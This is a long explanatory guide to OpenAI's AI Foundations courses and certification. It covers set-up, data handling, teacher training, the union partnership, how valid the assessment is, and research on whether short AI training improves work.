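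People should check that their ChatGPT account includes ChatGPT Work before they begin. ChatGPT Work tasks use more credits than ordinary chats, so the exercises may use up some of an account's allowance.

### What learners found

Detailed accounts by learners are scarce, and the two most useful ones concern related courses, not AI Foundations itself.

*Fiz o curso de agentes de IA da OpenAI* (Rockweew, 2026), an article on a Brazilian technology site, reviews Agents and Workflows favourably. It is written in the first person but credits the technology site ZDNET as its source and uses ZDNET's screenshots, including one of the certificate, so it is safer to read it as a retelling of ZDNET's review than as an independent opinion.

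In this account, the course combines videos, text, screen recordings and exercises with a final project in ChatGPT and ChatGPT Work. The reviewer, who has a background in educational technology, thought the teaching was solid and particularly liked the diagrams for deciding between a chat and an agent. The course moved quickly through each topic but covered enough for a beginner to start using the tool. The reviewer found the 20-question assessment harder than expected and was glad of it.

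The main gap was OpenAI Dots, which the course didn't cover. Rockweew attributes this to how fast AI changes, and any course built around a company's products will have the same problem. The course is entirely in English. Rockweew thinks the visuals and demonstrations help people with limited English follow it, though they would still have to read the assessment questions.

The other account is by Miguel Guhlin (2025), an educator who has developed several online courses about generative AI. Guhlin took the Coursera course ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers soon after its launch and found the opening "fairly straightforward". Guhlin also noted its quick videos with transcripts, practical tips and contributions from working teachers.

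Both reviewers already knew a good deal about teaching or AI, so they can judge whether a course is clear better than they can judge how a nervous first-time user would manage. Guhlin found the start easy, but a teacher who has never opened ChatGPT could find it demanding.

According to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program*, OpenAI thinks the most helpful part of its training is the time people get to try AI on work that matters to them, alongside peers and with coaching from OpenAI mentors. Someone taking AI Foundations alone gets that time without the peers or mentors. Taking the course in the same week as a colleague and comparing prompts and results afterwards would replace some of what's missing at no cost.

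## Running the courses in a company, college or school

An organisation can give people colleagues on the same course and working time to take it, which they lack when they learn alone. Organisations invited by OpenAI can use the OpenAI Certified app, which takes some setting up and leads to a credential from the certification programme. Others can send people to the free Academy courses, which need almost no preparation but give the organiser less control.

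### Setting up the OpenAI Certified app

Once the invitation arrives, an administrator has to switch the app on for the organisation's ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI gives these steps:

1. Open the admin settings in ChatGPT and select "Permissions & roles".
2. Under "Workspace", find "Connected data" and check that "Allow members to use apps" is on.
3. Select "Apps", then the "Directory" tab.
4. Find OpenAI Certified and select "Enable".
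5. If the workspace uses custom roles, select "Configure access" and choose the roles that can use the app.
6. Complete the rest of the set-up.

The setting in step 2 appears to cover apps in general, so an IT department that has kept it off would have to consider other apps as well as the course. The role limits in step 5 are useful for a trial. A company could open the app to forty people in customer service, find out where they get stuck, and open it to everyone else a month later.

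Once the app is enabled, each learner still has to connect to it. They open "Settings" in ChatGPT, select "Plugins" and "Browse plugins", find OpenAI Certified, and select "Connect" or "Install Plugin". A consent screen then leads to Coursera, where they sign in or create an account and allow access. They can then open the app from the tools menu or by typing "@OpenAI Certified" in a message.

The Credly account can wait until the email with the credential arrives.

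Email addresses are likely to cause trouble. An employee who has used Coursera before may still be signed in there with a personal address, and ChatGPT can take them straight to the new course. The credential may then end up under the personal address while the employee looks for it under the work one. Telling everyone which address to use before they connect can help prevent this.

The surveys at the start and end of the course are easy to overlook, but someone who passes the final assessment and skips the last survey won't get the credential. An organiser who books a room for the course should allow time for both surveys.

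OpenAI's instructions for the app don't mention a way for administrators to see who has finished. An organiser who needs that information should ask the account representative before the launch. If administrators can't see it, the organiser can ask learners to send in the link to their Credly record.

### Where the data goes

Suppose someone at the furniture company from the earlier example takes an assessment in the app in which they role-play telling a customer that her chairs will be late. The role-play takes place in ChatGPT, and Coursera may receive a score and a short summary, but not the transcript.

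OpenAI says Coursera receives progress, results and "assessment-related inputs/outputs", which may include answers typed into other kinds of test. Learners should therefore keep real customers' names out of their answers.

Coursera doesn't receive the employee's other chats or saved memories (details ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations). ChatGPT may still use those memories during the course. If the employee once mentioned working in furniture sales, its explanations might use examples about sofas.

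OpenAI says it doesn't use customers' content or memories to evaluate or improve the certification programme. The exceptions are assessment answers and survey responses. Learners submit these as part of the course, so OpenAI may use them to run and evaluate it. OpenAI also processes technical data, such as performance figures and signs of abuse, to keep ChatGPT working. This data contains no customer content, and OpenAI says it won't use the data to train general or commercial models without the customer's explicit consent.

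The employer may be able to see more than Coursera can, because enterprise customers can export conversations through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, and those exports may include conversations from the course. Nothing in the export identifies them as course work, so a compliance officer could read an employee's argument with a furious customer without realising that ChatGPT was playing the customer.

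Employees may assume a practice space is private, so the organiser should explain the exports before anyone starts. The exports are also a poor way to count who has taken the course, because the label is missing.

### Using the Academy instead

With the Academy, the organiser can send people a link without an invitation or any set-up by an administrator. Contractors, volunteers and others without an account in the organisation's workspace can also take the courses.

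Tracking learners' progress is harder. OpenAI offers reports on participation and completion to organisations that ask their OpenAI account team, but doesn't say what the reports contain or who qualifies for them. A small charity whose staff use free ChatGPT accounts probably has no account team. It could collect links to their Accredible badges instead, although this would miss anyone who finished a course without taking the assessment.

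Many organisations run their training through a learning management system (LMS), where staff find their courses and managers see who has completed them. Organisations can't yet export Academy courses or import them into an LMS. OpenAI is working on packages in SCORM, a standard format for moving courses between systems, but gives no release date. Until then, an organiser can create an LMS entry that links to the Academy and ask learners to upload their badge.

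OpenAI keeps the courses on its own site so that it can update them as its products change. This is reasonable, because a company that imported a copy this autumn might still be teaching outdated menus next year.

OpenAI is also piloting a programme in which organisations lead Academy workshops themselves. According to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program*, an organisation nominates staff, who learn the curriculum and how to guide a practical session. They must pass an assessment of their facilitation skills before leading one. The pilot is for partners such as schools, workforce organisations, small-business networks and community groups.

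### What the pilots have produced

Walmart has said the most about its pilot. It opened its OpenAI certificate to staff in early June 2026, nine months after OpenAI named it as a partner. Fortune (2026) reported that every Walmart worker in the United States could now take it.

Modern Retail's *Walmart is training store-level employees to use AI* (2026) describes a training programme that covers AI fluency, responsible use and human judgement. ChatGPT asks employees about their goals and explains how it could help, perhaps by creating an agenda or drafting a message. The training also varies by job. A store manager might learn how AI can help with coaching and planning, and someone in merchandising might learn to use it to analyse information.

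Darlene Lane, a learning and development manager who joined Walmart 43 years ago, was the first person to complete the certificate. Lane, self-described as "probably the least technical person that you will ever meet", found the course easy to follow and has since asked AI for ideas for training activities. This is encouraging, but Lane works in training and was speaking to reporters at a Walmart event. A cashier fitting the course around shifts might have a different experience.

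Walmart also told reporters about a logistics manager who built an app to help drivers find loads that would get them home on time. That manager had completed Walmart's Google certificate, not the OpenAI one.

OpenAI, Walmart and the other employers and public bodies in the pilot do not appear to have published how many employees enrolled, finished or passed. OpenAI planned to spend the first couple of months learning from its partners, but a year later there are no public findings.

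There are no public results from the two university pilots either. California State University (CSU) could provide a very large test, since it has more than 470,000 students and 61,000 staff and has offered ChatGPT Edu to all of them since February 2025. Its timeline, *Reimagining AI in Higher Education*, runs to April 2026 and includes a hackathon for about 160 students, but not the OpenAI certification pilot. The university also surveyed more than 94,000 students and staff and found that 95% had used at least one AI tool, but that figure covers AI use in general, not OpenAI's courses.

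San Diego State University (SDSU), a CSU campus, publishes figures for its own short course on academic uses of AI. SDSU's *AAAI Micro-Credential* lists 11,755 participants and 3,271 badges by October 2025, or about 28 badges for every 100 participants. The badge is optional and costs $25, so some people may have finished the course without buying one. The badge rate was 22% among SDSU's own students and 62% among students listed under the wider CSU system.

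Without completion figures from OpenAI's pilots, an organiser can't predict how many people will finish. It makes sense to start with one group and record how many people were invited, how many started and how many earned the credential. If most people stop at the Coursera sign-in, the organiser can fix that before inviting everyone else.

### The teachers' courses

OpenAI's ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers is a course for K–12 teachers (kindergarten to the end of high school in the United States). It explains how ChatGPT works and how to navigate and personalise it, then applies it to classroom and administrative tasks.

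At launch, OpenAI planned to bring the course into ChatGPT, including ChatGPT for Teachers, its free version for educators, in early 2026. Teachers could have learned and practised in the same place. But OpenAI still lists only Enterprise and Edu workspaces as eligible for the OpenAI Certified app, so teachers with a free account probably have to take the course on Coursera.

OpenAI also promised more certifications for teachers. AI for Educators, its newer Academy course, is in effect the successor, but teachers earn only a badge for it. In the course, they use ChatGPT to create lesson plans, activities, assessments and messages, then review the results against their learning goals and any other requirements.

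For a school planning a training day, the main difference between the courses is length. AI for Educators takes 45 minutes, which leaves time for each department to try the method on next week's lessons. The five-hour Coursera course would fill most of the day or several after-school sessions. A school could reasonably give everyone the short course and offer the long one to volunteers.

OpenAI has also run larger events, such as its AI Skills Jam for K–12 educators, which drew more than 1,600 teachers, administrators and district leaders in eight American cities.

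Unlike most companies, schools have to check whether their learners may use AI at all. In September 2026, New York City announced that pupils in its public schools could not use AI for a year, with exceptions only at some high schools. Sparks (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, supports the ban and wants trained teachers to examine AI materials before anyone considers lifting it. Teacher training can therefore still be useful where pupils can't use the tools.

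Another concern is whether teachers may upload student work. Sparks reports that Anthropic, which offers a rival tool called Claude for Teachers, warned in August that doing so might break FERPA, the federal law on student records, unless the district had given additional approval. Teachers who use ChatGPT should ask their district whether they need the same approval. For the course exercises, they can use a made-up student essay instead.

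### The partnership with the American Federation of Teachers

OpenAI also pays for teacher training that it doesn't run. In July 2025 it helped the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, launch the National Academy for AI Instruction. The National Academy is a separate organisation from OpenAI Academy and aims to train 400,000 K–12 educators over five years, about one in ten American teachers.

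OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) says the company is contributing $10 million over five years, with $8 million in direct funding and $2 million in in-kind help, such as engineering support and computing access. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million and Anthropic $500,000, for a total of $23 million.

The academy's funding comes to less than $60 for each teacher it hopes to train, including $25 from OpenAI. Alex Kotran, who runs the non-profit AI Education Project, called the sum "symbolic at best" for companies of that size, though he thought the union's involvement could make the training more acceptable to school districts.

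The money pays for a training centre in Manhattan, centres elsewhere, and online and in-person workshops. Teachers can find the academy's free training and webinars on the *National Academy for AI Instruction* page of Share My Lesson, the union's site for teaching materials.

*Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) describes a three-hour AFT workshop in San Antonio with about 50 educators. They made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two tools designed for schools. Gabriela Aguirre, who teaches first grade in two languages, left with a plan for illustrated flashcards in English and Spanish. One high-school English teacher asked whether AI would replace them.

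### The dispute over vendors in schools

Critics object that AI companies are paying to train teachers on products the companies want schools to adopt. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, called the union's academy "a gigantic public experiment that no one has asked for" and compared it to a storefront. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) includes several versions of this objection.

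Matt Miller, a Spanish teacher who has written a book on AI for educators, expected a sales pitch, based on the company training he had seen. "It all sort of funnels back to their product," he said. He added that these sessions tend to cover only briefly the problem many teachers most want help with, which is pupils letting AI do their thinking for them.

Benjamin Riley, founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance, saw an attempt by the companies to gain market share and doubted that union members wanted AI training. He thought the union should help teachers understand how learning works. Zarek Drozda, who leads a coalition for data science education, welcomed the companies' money but worried that the training would cover how to use the tools but not how they work or when they might be wrong.

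The terms of the partnership give critics some support. OpenAI's contribution includes priority access to its technology, credits for building classroom tools with its models, and help connecting AI tools to schools' learning systems. A district that accepts all of these may find it inconvenient to switch companies later. The companies will also gain a "wealth of information" about adapting their products to classrooms, according to Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025).

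The union replies that it controls the training. Educators design and lead the sessions, which use several companies' tools, and the union owns the materials. Rob Weil, the AFT's director of research, policy and field programs, said companies must accept that neutrality to take part. "This can't be about product selling," he said. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, told Gecker that the union had approached the companies because nobody else was offering to help.

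OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the reporter who gathered the critics' objections. At the academy's launch, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued that AI is coming anyway and that the classroom is the best place to start spreading its benefits widely. OpenAI also said that teachers should lead the conversation about AI in schools. Neither argument resolves Miller's worry, because a company can believe both and still run a session that sells its product.

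The union's answer is stronger, and the San Antonio workshop supports it, since teachers there used ChatGPT alongside its competitors. But the answer applies only to the union's academy. OpenAI's own courses for teachers use ChatGPT, and the union doesn't control them. A school that runs AI for Educators can't cite the union's terms as evidence that its training is neutral.

The union has since tried to set terms for the products too. In September 2026 its academy published a binding standard on student data, which bars companies from using it for advertising or, with narrow safety exceptions, for training AI models. Companies must also report data breaches within 72 hours. If a company breaks the rules, districts can cancel their contracts and seek damages, according to Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*.

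The standard still lets Microsoft improve its products using data about how people use its tools, once Microsoft has removed identifying details, but Sparks notes that AI models can often identify the people such data describes.

Microsoft signed first, and Anthropic followed in November, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) reported. OpenAI doesn't appear to have signed as of early December 2026, although Weingarten said in September that the company was willing to make such an agreement and that talks were continuing.

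OpenAI is a founding partner of the National Academy for AI Instruction. The academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) applies to any company the academy engages to provide AI services, and companies that can't meet it "are not eligible to serve the Academy". Because the standard covers services to the academy, a district that wants its teachers to use ChatGPT should check the data terms in its own contract with OpenAI and not assume that the standard applies.

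A school can address much of the objection to OpenAI's courses by changing how it runs them. One of its own teachers could lead the session and have everyone try the same lesson plan in ChatGPT and a second chatbot. The group could then spend twenty minutes on Miller's problem and decide which parts of next week's homework pupils should do without AI.

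## What passing the assessment shows

Someone with the badge for the Academy version of AI Foundations has scored at least 80% on a short online assessment. That is useful to an employer if the questions test the ability to use AI at work, if the same person would probably pass again next week, and if there was a good reason for choosing 80%.

### What makes a test good

A test has high validity if it measures what people take it to measure. The chapter *Validity* in the testing profession's standards applies this idea to each interpretation of a score rather than to the test as a whole, so each interpretation needs its own evidence. Passing a quiz on AI Foundations could be good evidence that an office worker remembers the course, but poor evidence that she can use ChatGPT to write a usable customer email.

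A test is reliable if people who take it twice, without learning or forgetting anything in between, get similar scores. Short tests tend to be less reliable because one lucky guess or misread question affects the score more. A reliable test can still measure the wrong skill. A typing test would give the office worker about the same score every week, but it wouldn't show whether she checks ChatGPT's answers.

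The pass mark needs its own justification. Zieky and Perie explain how testing organisations can set a pass mark for school tests in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. Experts first describe what people at the passing level should be able to do. A panel of 10 to 15 trained judges then turns this description into a score, for example by estimating how likely such people are to know the answer to each question. The organisers record how they reached the score and check whether the results make sense after the first round of testing.

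No method of setting a pass mark is purely objective, according to Zieky and Perie. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to fail a person who deserves to pass or to pass a person who deserves to fail. For occupational credentials, the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) reproduces a more specific rule that the pass mark should depend on the knowledge and skills people need to do the job acceptably.

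Suppose the judges expected a barely competent ChatGPT user to get 65% of the Academy's questions right. A pass mark of 80% would then fail many people who can do the work. If the judges expected 95%, the same pass mark would be too low.

### The odds of passing

Each Academy assessment has 10 to 20 questions, drawn at random from a bank of 50. The pass mark is 80%, so a learner needs 8 correct answers out of 10 or 16 out of 20. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 80%. Anyone who fails can try again with a new random selection, and OpenAI doesn't mention a limit on attempts or a waiting period.

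Under these rules, a learner who has a 70% chance of getting any given question right scores below the pass mark on average, but can still pass. If getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right, this learner passes a 10-question test 38% of the time. That is the sum of the chances of getting eight right (23%), nine right (12%) and all ten right (3%). On a 20-question test, the chance of passing falls to 24%, because good and bad luck have more opportunity to cancel out.

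The table gives the chance of passing for learners with different levels of knowledge. The columns for three attempts assume that the learner stops after passing and learns nothing between attempts.

| Chance of getting each question right | 10 questions, one attempt | 10 questions, three attempts | 20 questions, one attempt | 20 questions, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 0.04% | 0.12% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
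| 50% | 5% | 16% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 38% | 76% | 24% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 97% | 63% | 95% |
| 90% | 93% | Over 99% | 96% | Over 99% |

The assessment is good at stopping people who only guess. If each question has four options, about one guesser in 2,400 would pass a 10-question test on the first attempt. OpenAI doesn't state the format, and guessing would work better on true-or-false questions. Someone who knows half the answers will probably fail too, even with three attempts.

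The assessment is much worse at separating people who know most of the material from people who know nearly all of it. With three attempts, the 70% learner is more likely than not to earn the badge at either length, and the 90% learner almost certainly will, so an employer can't tell them apart by the badge.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of reliability. If the 70% learner took two different 10-question tests, they would pass one and fail the other 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. With two 20-question tests, this would happen 36% of the time. For the 90% learner, the corresponding figures are 13% and 8%. The result is therefore fairly reliable for strong learners but unreliable for those near the pass mark, whom it is meant to separate.

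A test-taker's answers are not fully independent. Someone who skipped the lesson on checking sources, for example, might miss every question about it. Scores therefore vary more than the calculation suggests, and the advantage of a 20-question test is probably smaller.

### What a learner sees on a retake

When a retake draws a new random selection from a bank of only 50 questions, it will often include old ones. A 20-question test has a 60% chance of leaving out any given question, so the chance that three tests in a row leave it out is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. After three attempts, a learner has therefore seen about 78% of the bank on average, or 39 questions. With 10-question tests, the average is about 24.

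This makes retakes easier than the table implies. On the second attempt at a 20-question test, about eight questions will be repeats. If the 70% learner has looked up the answers from the first attempt and gets all eight repeats right, they need only eight of the twelve new questions to pass, and their chance of passing rises from 24% to 72%. By the third attempt, about thirteen questions will be repeats, and the chance is about 97%.

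This isn't necessarily bad for the learner, since looking up an answer after getting it wrong is a normal way to study. Some people will understand the subject better by the third attempt, while others will only have memorised the answers. The badge looks the same in both cases, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it records the number of attempts.

The software company SAS has similar rules for its free knowledge badges, with 20 to 30 questions, a pass mark of 80% and unlimited retakes, but it makes people wait 24 hours between attempts. The wait slows learners who work through the question bank by retaking the test, but doesn't stop them. A bigger bank would do more to prevent this, because with 200 questions, a second attempt at a 20-question test would include only about two repeats.

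### Knowing the advice and following it

Even a perfectly reliable quiz might test the wrong thing. AI Foundations is about writing clear prompts, adding context and checking the output. A multiple-choice question can test whether a learner recognises the best of four prompts, but not easily whether the learner would think to include the delivery date and the limits in a prompt for a message to a customer about her late chairs, because the question's author has already thought of them.

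ETS, the testing organisation OpenAI named at the launch, assesses knowledge and practical skill separately in its own AI-skills product, Futurenav Adapt AI. According to Reworked's *ETS Solutions Launches Futurenav Adapt AI*, the product has separate assessments for how employees see and use AI tools, what they know about AI, and how they handle workplace scenarios and prompt-writing tasks. If the Academy's questions are multiple choice, as the question bank and automatic retakes suggest, its assessment is closest to the knowledge test. Some people who pass will also write good prompts, but the assessment wouldn't have required them to show that.

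How much this matters depends on what OpenAI claims. For the Academy badge, it claims only that the learner completed the course and passed the assessment, which is true of anyone who follows the rules. It claimed that the pilot version of the certification verifies "job-ready AI skills", which needs far more evidence because someone can recognize a good prompt and still send a customer a promise that a supplier can't keep.

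ETS's standards for its own tests are a useful yardstick here. If the marketing material for a test promises a particular outcome, those responsible must provide evidence that it will occur. They must also avoid titles that suggest the test measures something it doesn't, and should have a plan for gathering evidence of validity before the test goes into use. ETS asks for more evidence when a wrong conclusion could do more harm. By that rule, a free quiz that people take to check their own understanding needs little evidence, but one that decides who gets an interview needs a lot.

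Convincing evidence for the "job-ready" claim might come from giving certified and uncertified employees the same few tasks and having managers mark the work without knowing who was certified. OpenAI's launch post contains no such evidence.

### Role-plays in the OpenAI Certified app

The app may come closer to testing the skill, because some of its assessments are role-plays. An employee asked to calm an angry customer has to come up with a reply rather than pick the best one from a list. OpenAI says AI writes the feedback summary but doesn't say whether it also sets the score, although that seems likely for a course inside a chatbot.

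Researchers have studied how well this kind of assessment can work, though not OpenAI's version. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assessment at Google Research. In the study, 188 Americans aged 18 to 25 held half-hour conversations with three AI teammates about a science task or a debate. The study measured two parts of collaboration, resolving conflicts and managing a project. In some conversations, a single AI model wrote the lines for all three teammates and steered the discussion towards one of the two skills, for instance by having a teammate start an argument and keep it going until the participant had shown how they would handle it. In the others, a separate model played each teammate and nothing steered the discussion.

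When the model steered the conversation towards the skill being assessed, 85% of conversations contained enough evidence to score conflict resolution and 92% enough to score project management. Conversations with unsteered teammates contained significantly less evidence. Telling participants to concentrate on a skill made no significant difference. A role-play therefore has to present the kind of difficulty that calls for the skill. For example, an AI customer who accepts any delivery date would give an employee no chance to show how they deal with a complaint.

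Two human experts rated some of the conversations, and a separate AI system, which the team had calibrated against human ratings, scored them too. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with kappa values between 0.45 and 0.64, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The AI agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports replacing a human marker with a cheaper AI one, but a borderline candidate might pass with one marker and fail with another.

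AI scoring did better in a second test, where the task had many separately marked parts. The AI's total scores for 180 students' creative projects had a correlation of 0.88 with the experts' totals, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding up many small judgements evens out some of the disagreements between the AI and the experts.

Globerson and colleagues tested the scoring system with simulated participants. They told an AI to act at a certain level of skill and checked whether the system recovered that level. This can reveal faults in the scoring, but it can't show that people with high scores are good colleagues. They didn't check the scores against how people perform at work. They thought reports from managers or teachers would be the most reliable check but largely impractical to collect.

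OpenAI would need to answer the same questions about its role-plays, including how often its scores match those of trained people. AI scoring is attractive for a company that wants to certify 10 million people. ETS researchers Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) note in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that generative AI reduces the work of building a system to mark written answers. Saving that work is reasonable if someone still checks the marks.

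*AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026) reports that speakers at a university admissions event advised universities to ask why a test uses AI, insist on a clear explanation of what the AI does, and make sure that people remain accountable for the outcome. Employers could follow the same advice. An organisation in the pilot could start by asking its OpenAI account representative what happens when a learner disputes a role-play score.

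### The hands-on project

The project that OpenAI promised for full certification could provide better evidence than a quiz or a role-play. Suppose an employee at the furniture company submitted their prompts for a batch of emails about late orders, along with ChatGPT's drafts and the corrected versions. A marker could see whether the employee noticed the unauthorised promise about 17 December, and whether the final emails were good enough to send.

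A project has weaknesses too. It usually covers one task, so someone who does well on customer emails might do badly on a budget. Markers may disagree about it, and someone other than the candidate may have done the work. The usual remedies are a detailed marking guide, a second marker for borderline cases and a short conversation in which the candidate explains their decisions. These all take people's time, which would be expensive at the scale OpenAI has in mind.

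A year after the launch, OpenAI hasn't described the project. On its page for the app, OpenAI offers "OpenAI Certified credentials" but doesn't explain how it assesses learners. One sample prompt on the page is a request for completion and assessment results for the last 30 days, by team and role. If the app can supply those results, an employer could at least see what share of its own staff pass. A pass rate of 99% would suggest that the credential mostly records attendance, unless those staff were already very good.

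### What ETS has published about its part

ETS does not appear to have published anything about its work on OpenAI's courses. ETS's *Powering possibilities with AI* lists AI news, including the launch of Futurenav Adapt AI and several partnerships, but nothing about OpenAI.

ETS's role in other partnerships is clearer. For example, aiEDU, a non-profit that works on AI education in schools, says that under their agreement ETS will design, pilot and validate measures of AI competence for students, teachers, schools and districts. A school therefore knows what ETS is responsible for and can later ask to see the results. OpenAI promised that ETS would help ensure "psychometric rigor", which doesn't tell an employer what specific work or results to ask about.

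ETS may have done careful work on the pilot's assessment without announcing it, since testing companies often work for clients privately. But OpenAI made the promise about its certifications, and it has not said that ETS worked on the Academy assessments, so holders of an Academy badge have no public basis for presenting it as backed by ETS.

### Who took the test?

All the calculations above assume that the learner answered the questions alone. OpenAI doesn't mention any supervision, identity check or rule against outside help for the Academy assessments. Signing in shows which account was used, but not who answered the questions. A colleague could take the test, or the learner could paste each question into ChatGPT.

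Learners can paste the questions into a chatbot, which makes the pass mark much less meaningful. A chatbot that answered 95% of such questions correctly would pass a 10-question test about 99% of the time, whatever the learner knew. An AI agent that can operate a web browser could also try to click through the lessons and take the assessment itself, so the learner may not need to copy and paste anything. OpenAI gives no figures on how often this happens in its courses.

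Universities have a similar problem with coursework. In *AI-Generated Work Is Breaking the Links Between Degrees and Real Skills*, Downes (2026) comments on a summary of a paper by Yuke Meng, Xufeng Zhang and Han Li, who call the problem "synthetic credentialism". They argue that work done with AI can earn people credentials that no longer reliably indicate their abilities, and that institutions can't credibly tell human work from a machine's. The paper concerns academic work, but a free online course is even more exposed, because a lecturer may notice that a student can't discuss their own essay, while nobody at the Academy needs to speak to the learner.

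Okta, a security company, states that its *Assessment*, a 14-question test on its product for AI agents, is unsupervised and open-book. Learners may consult the course while they answer, so an employer knows that the badge doesn't show what a learner can remember. OpenAI could add a similar statement to its badges with very little effort.

At the other extreme, Certificates.dev's *Is this actually rigorous, or another AI badge?* describes a supervised exam with identity documents and a biometric check. Candidates work in a live codebase for two 90-minute sessions. Each sitting has newly generated tasks, so no question bank can leak. AI examiners and human experts score the work together, and a human makes the final decision. This is the company's own account of a product it sells, but the design deals with both memorised answers and impersonation.

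ETS also sells remote supervision that uses face and voice recognition and monitors candidates in real time. These checks cost money and intrude on people's privacy, so it would be odd to demand them for a free course that lasts about an hour. But employers should know that the course didn't use them. Someone who needs a supervised result has to take another company's exam.

### If using AI is the skill

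AI Foundations teaches people to use ChatGPT, so someone who passes with its help has arguably shown the skill that the badge represents. People will have the tool at work, and a test that bans it measures how well they do without it, which they will rarely have to do.

Learners should be free to use ChatGPT in an assessment when the task resembles the job. If they were asked to write an email about the late chairs, they would have to decide which facts to include, notice that the first draft made an unauthorised promise, and correct it. Two people with the same chatbot could produce very different emails, and the difference would partly reflect their skill.

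The argument fails for a multiple-choice quiz. Each question already contains the facts and the possible answers, so the learner only has to copy it into ChatGPT. Someone who writes excellent instructions and someone who has never used ChatGPT will get much the same answer, so the score doesn't measure the difference in their skill. If the quiz asks how to spot a mistake in AI output, a learner can submit the chatbot's answer without checking it, which is what the course warns against.

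The argument also doesn't cover cases where a friend takes the test for the learner or an agent completes the whole course unsupervised. Any skill involved in setting up the agent isn't the skill the badge describes, and the learner may have typed only one sentence.

A better assessment would allow AI and test what the person adds. It could give the learner the order record, the supplier's message and a ChatGPT draft with two errors, then ask for a version ready to send. A capable AI system might also find both errors, so the learner would need to explain the changes to someone in a five-minute conversation. Someone who understands the task could explain in a sentence or two why, for instance, the company shouldn't promise delivery on 17 December even though the arithmetic is correct.

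## Whether short AI training improves people's work

An hour of training can be worthwhile even if the badge proves little. OpenAI does not appear to have published a trial of either version of AI Foundations, so the best evidence comes from studies of other short courses. The most useful of these compare trained and untrained people who could all use AI.

After training, an employee at the furniture company who used to write every email by hand might start using ChatGPT for the late orders, get better drafts from it, or become more likely to notice that "will arrive on 17 December" is a promise the company can't make. These effects don't always go together. Someone who uses ChatGPT for twice as many emails and checks them no more carefully will probably send more mistakes.

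### Using AI more often

The clearest evidence is that short training leads more people to use AI. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, a second could choose to use a chatbot, and a third had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the chatbot from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points, or roughly a third of a letter grade, higher than untrained students with access. Students with access but no training scored no better than those without AI.

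Chen and Bao examined whether the training helped by persuading more students to use AI or by making them better at it. Their estimates favor the first explanation but are very uncertain. The gain also looks too large for that explanation alone. If the whole improvement came from the 15 extra students per 100 who used the chatbot because of the training, each of them would have had to gain about 1.8 grade points, nearly two full letter grades. Either the training also helped students who would have used AI anyway, or the true average gain is smaller than 0.27 grade points.

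People may not need a course to start using AI. In a 2023 experiment, described in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang had 453 professionals do writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. Two weeks later, those who had tried ChatGPT were twice as likely as the others to use it in their jobs, and after two months they were still 1.6 times as likely. ChatGPT was new then, so a first try would probably make less difference today.

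A much larger trial should show whether training increases AI use more than encouraging emails do. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a registered plan to divide about 10,000 employees at a large European bank into four equal groups, which would get short AI training, encouraging emails, both or neither. The investigators include staff of the Spanish bank BBVA and of OpenAI. The trial was due to end on 31 October 2026, and no results appear to be public yet. If the emails work as well as the training, a company could save a good deal of staff time by sending them instead. The main outcome is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools, which won't show whether their work improved.

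People who use AI for only one or two things may find more uses for it if they see examples from similar workplaces. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The startups that received this information found 44% more uses for AI than the others. Before the course starts, an organiser could easily try something similar by asking three colleagues to show everyone what they use ChatGPT for.

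### Getting better results

People don't always benefit from having access to a capable AI. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access gained little of that advantage, which leaves plenty of room for training to help.

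Among studies that included training, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, found the largest gains. In the spring of 2024, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants without technical jobs were asked to do data-science tasks. One group got ChatGPT and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other got training in using Google and programming websites. Among the 487 people who completed the experiment, the ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. Everyone who got ChatGPT also got training in it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the tool.

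Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, compared two kinds of training among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. One group learned Copilot's features and basic prompting. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it background and feedback over several messages. Each person then wrote a document responding to concerns about AI at the company. The second kind of training was associated with better documents, but only at the top of the quality range.

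Even that result is uncertain. One group attended in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and some people never handed in a document. An AI model graded the documents, and their length affected its marks. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

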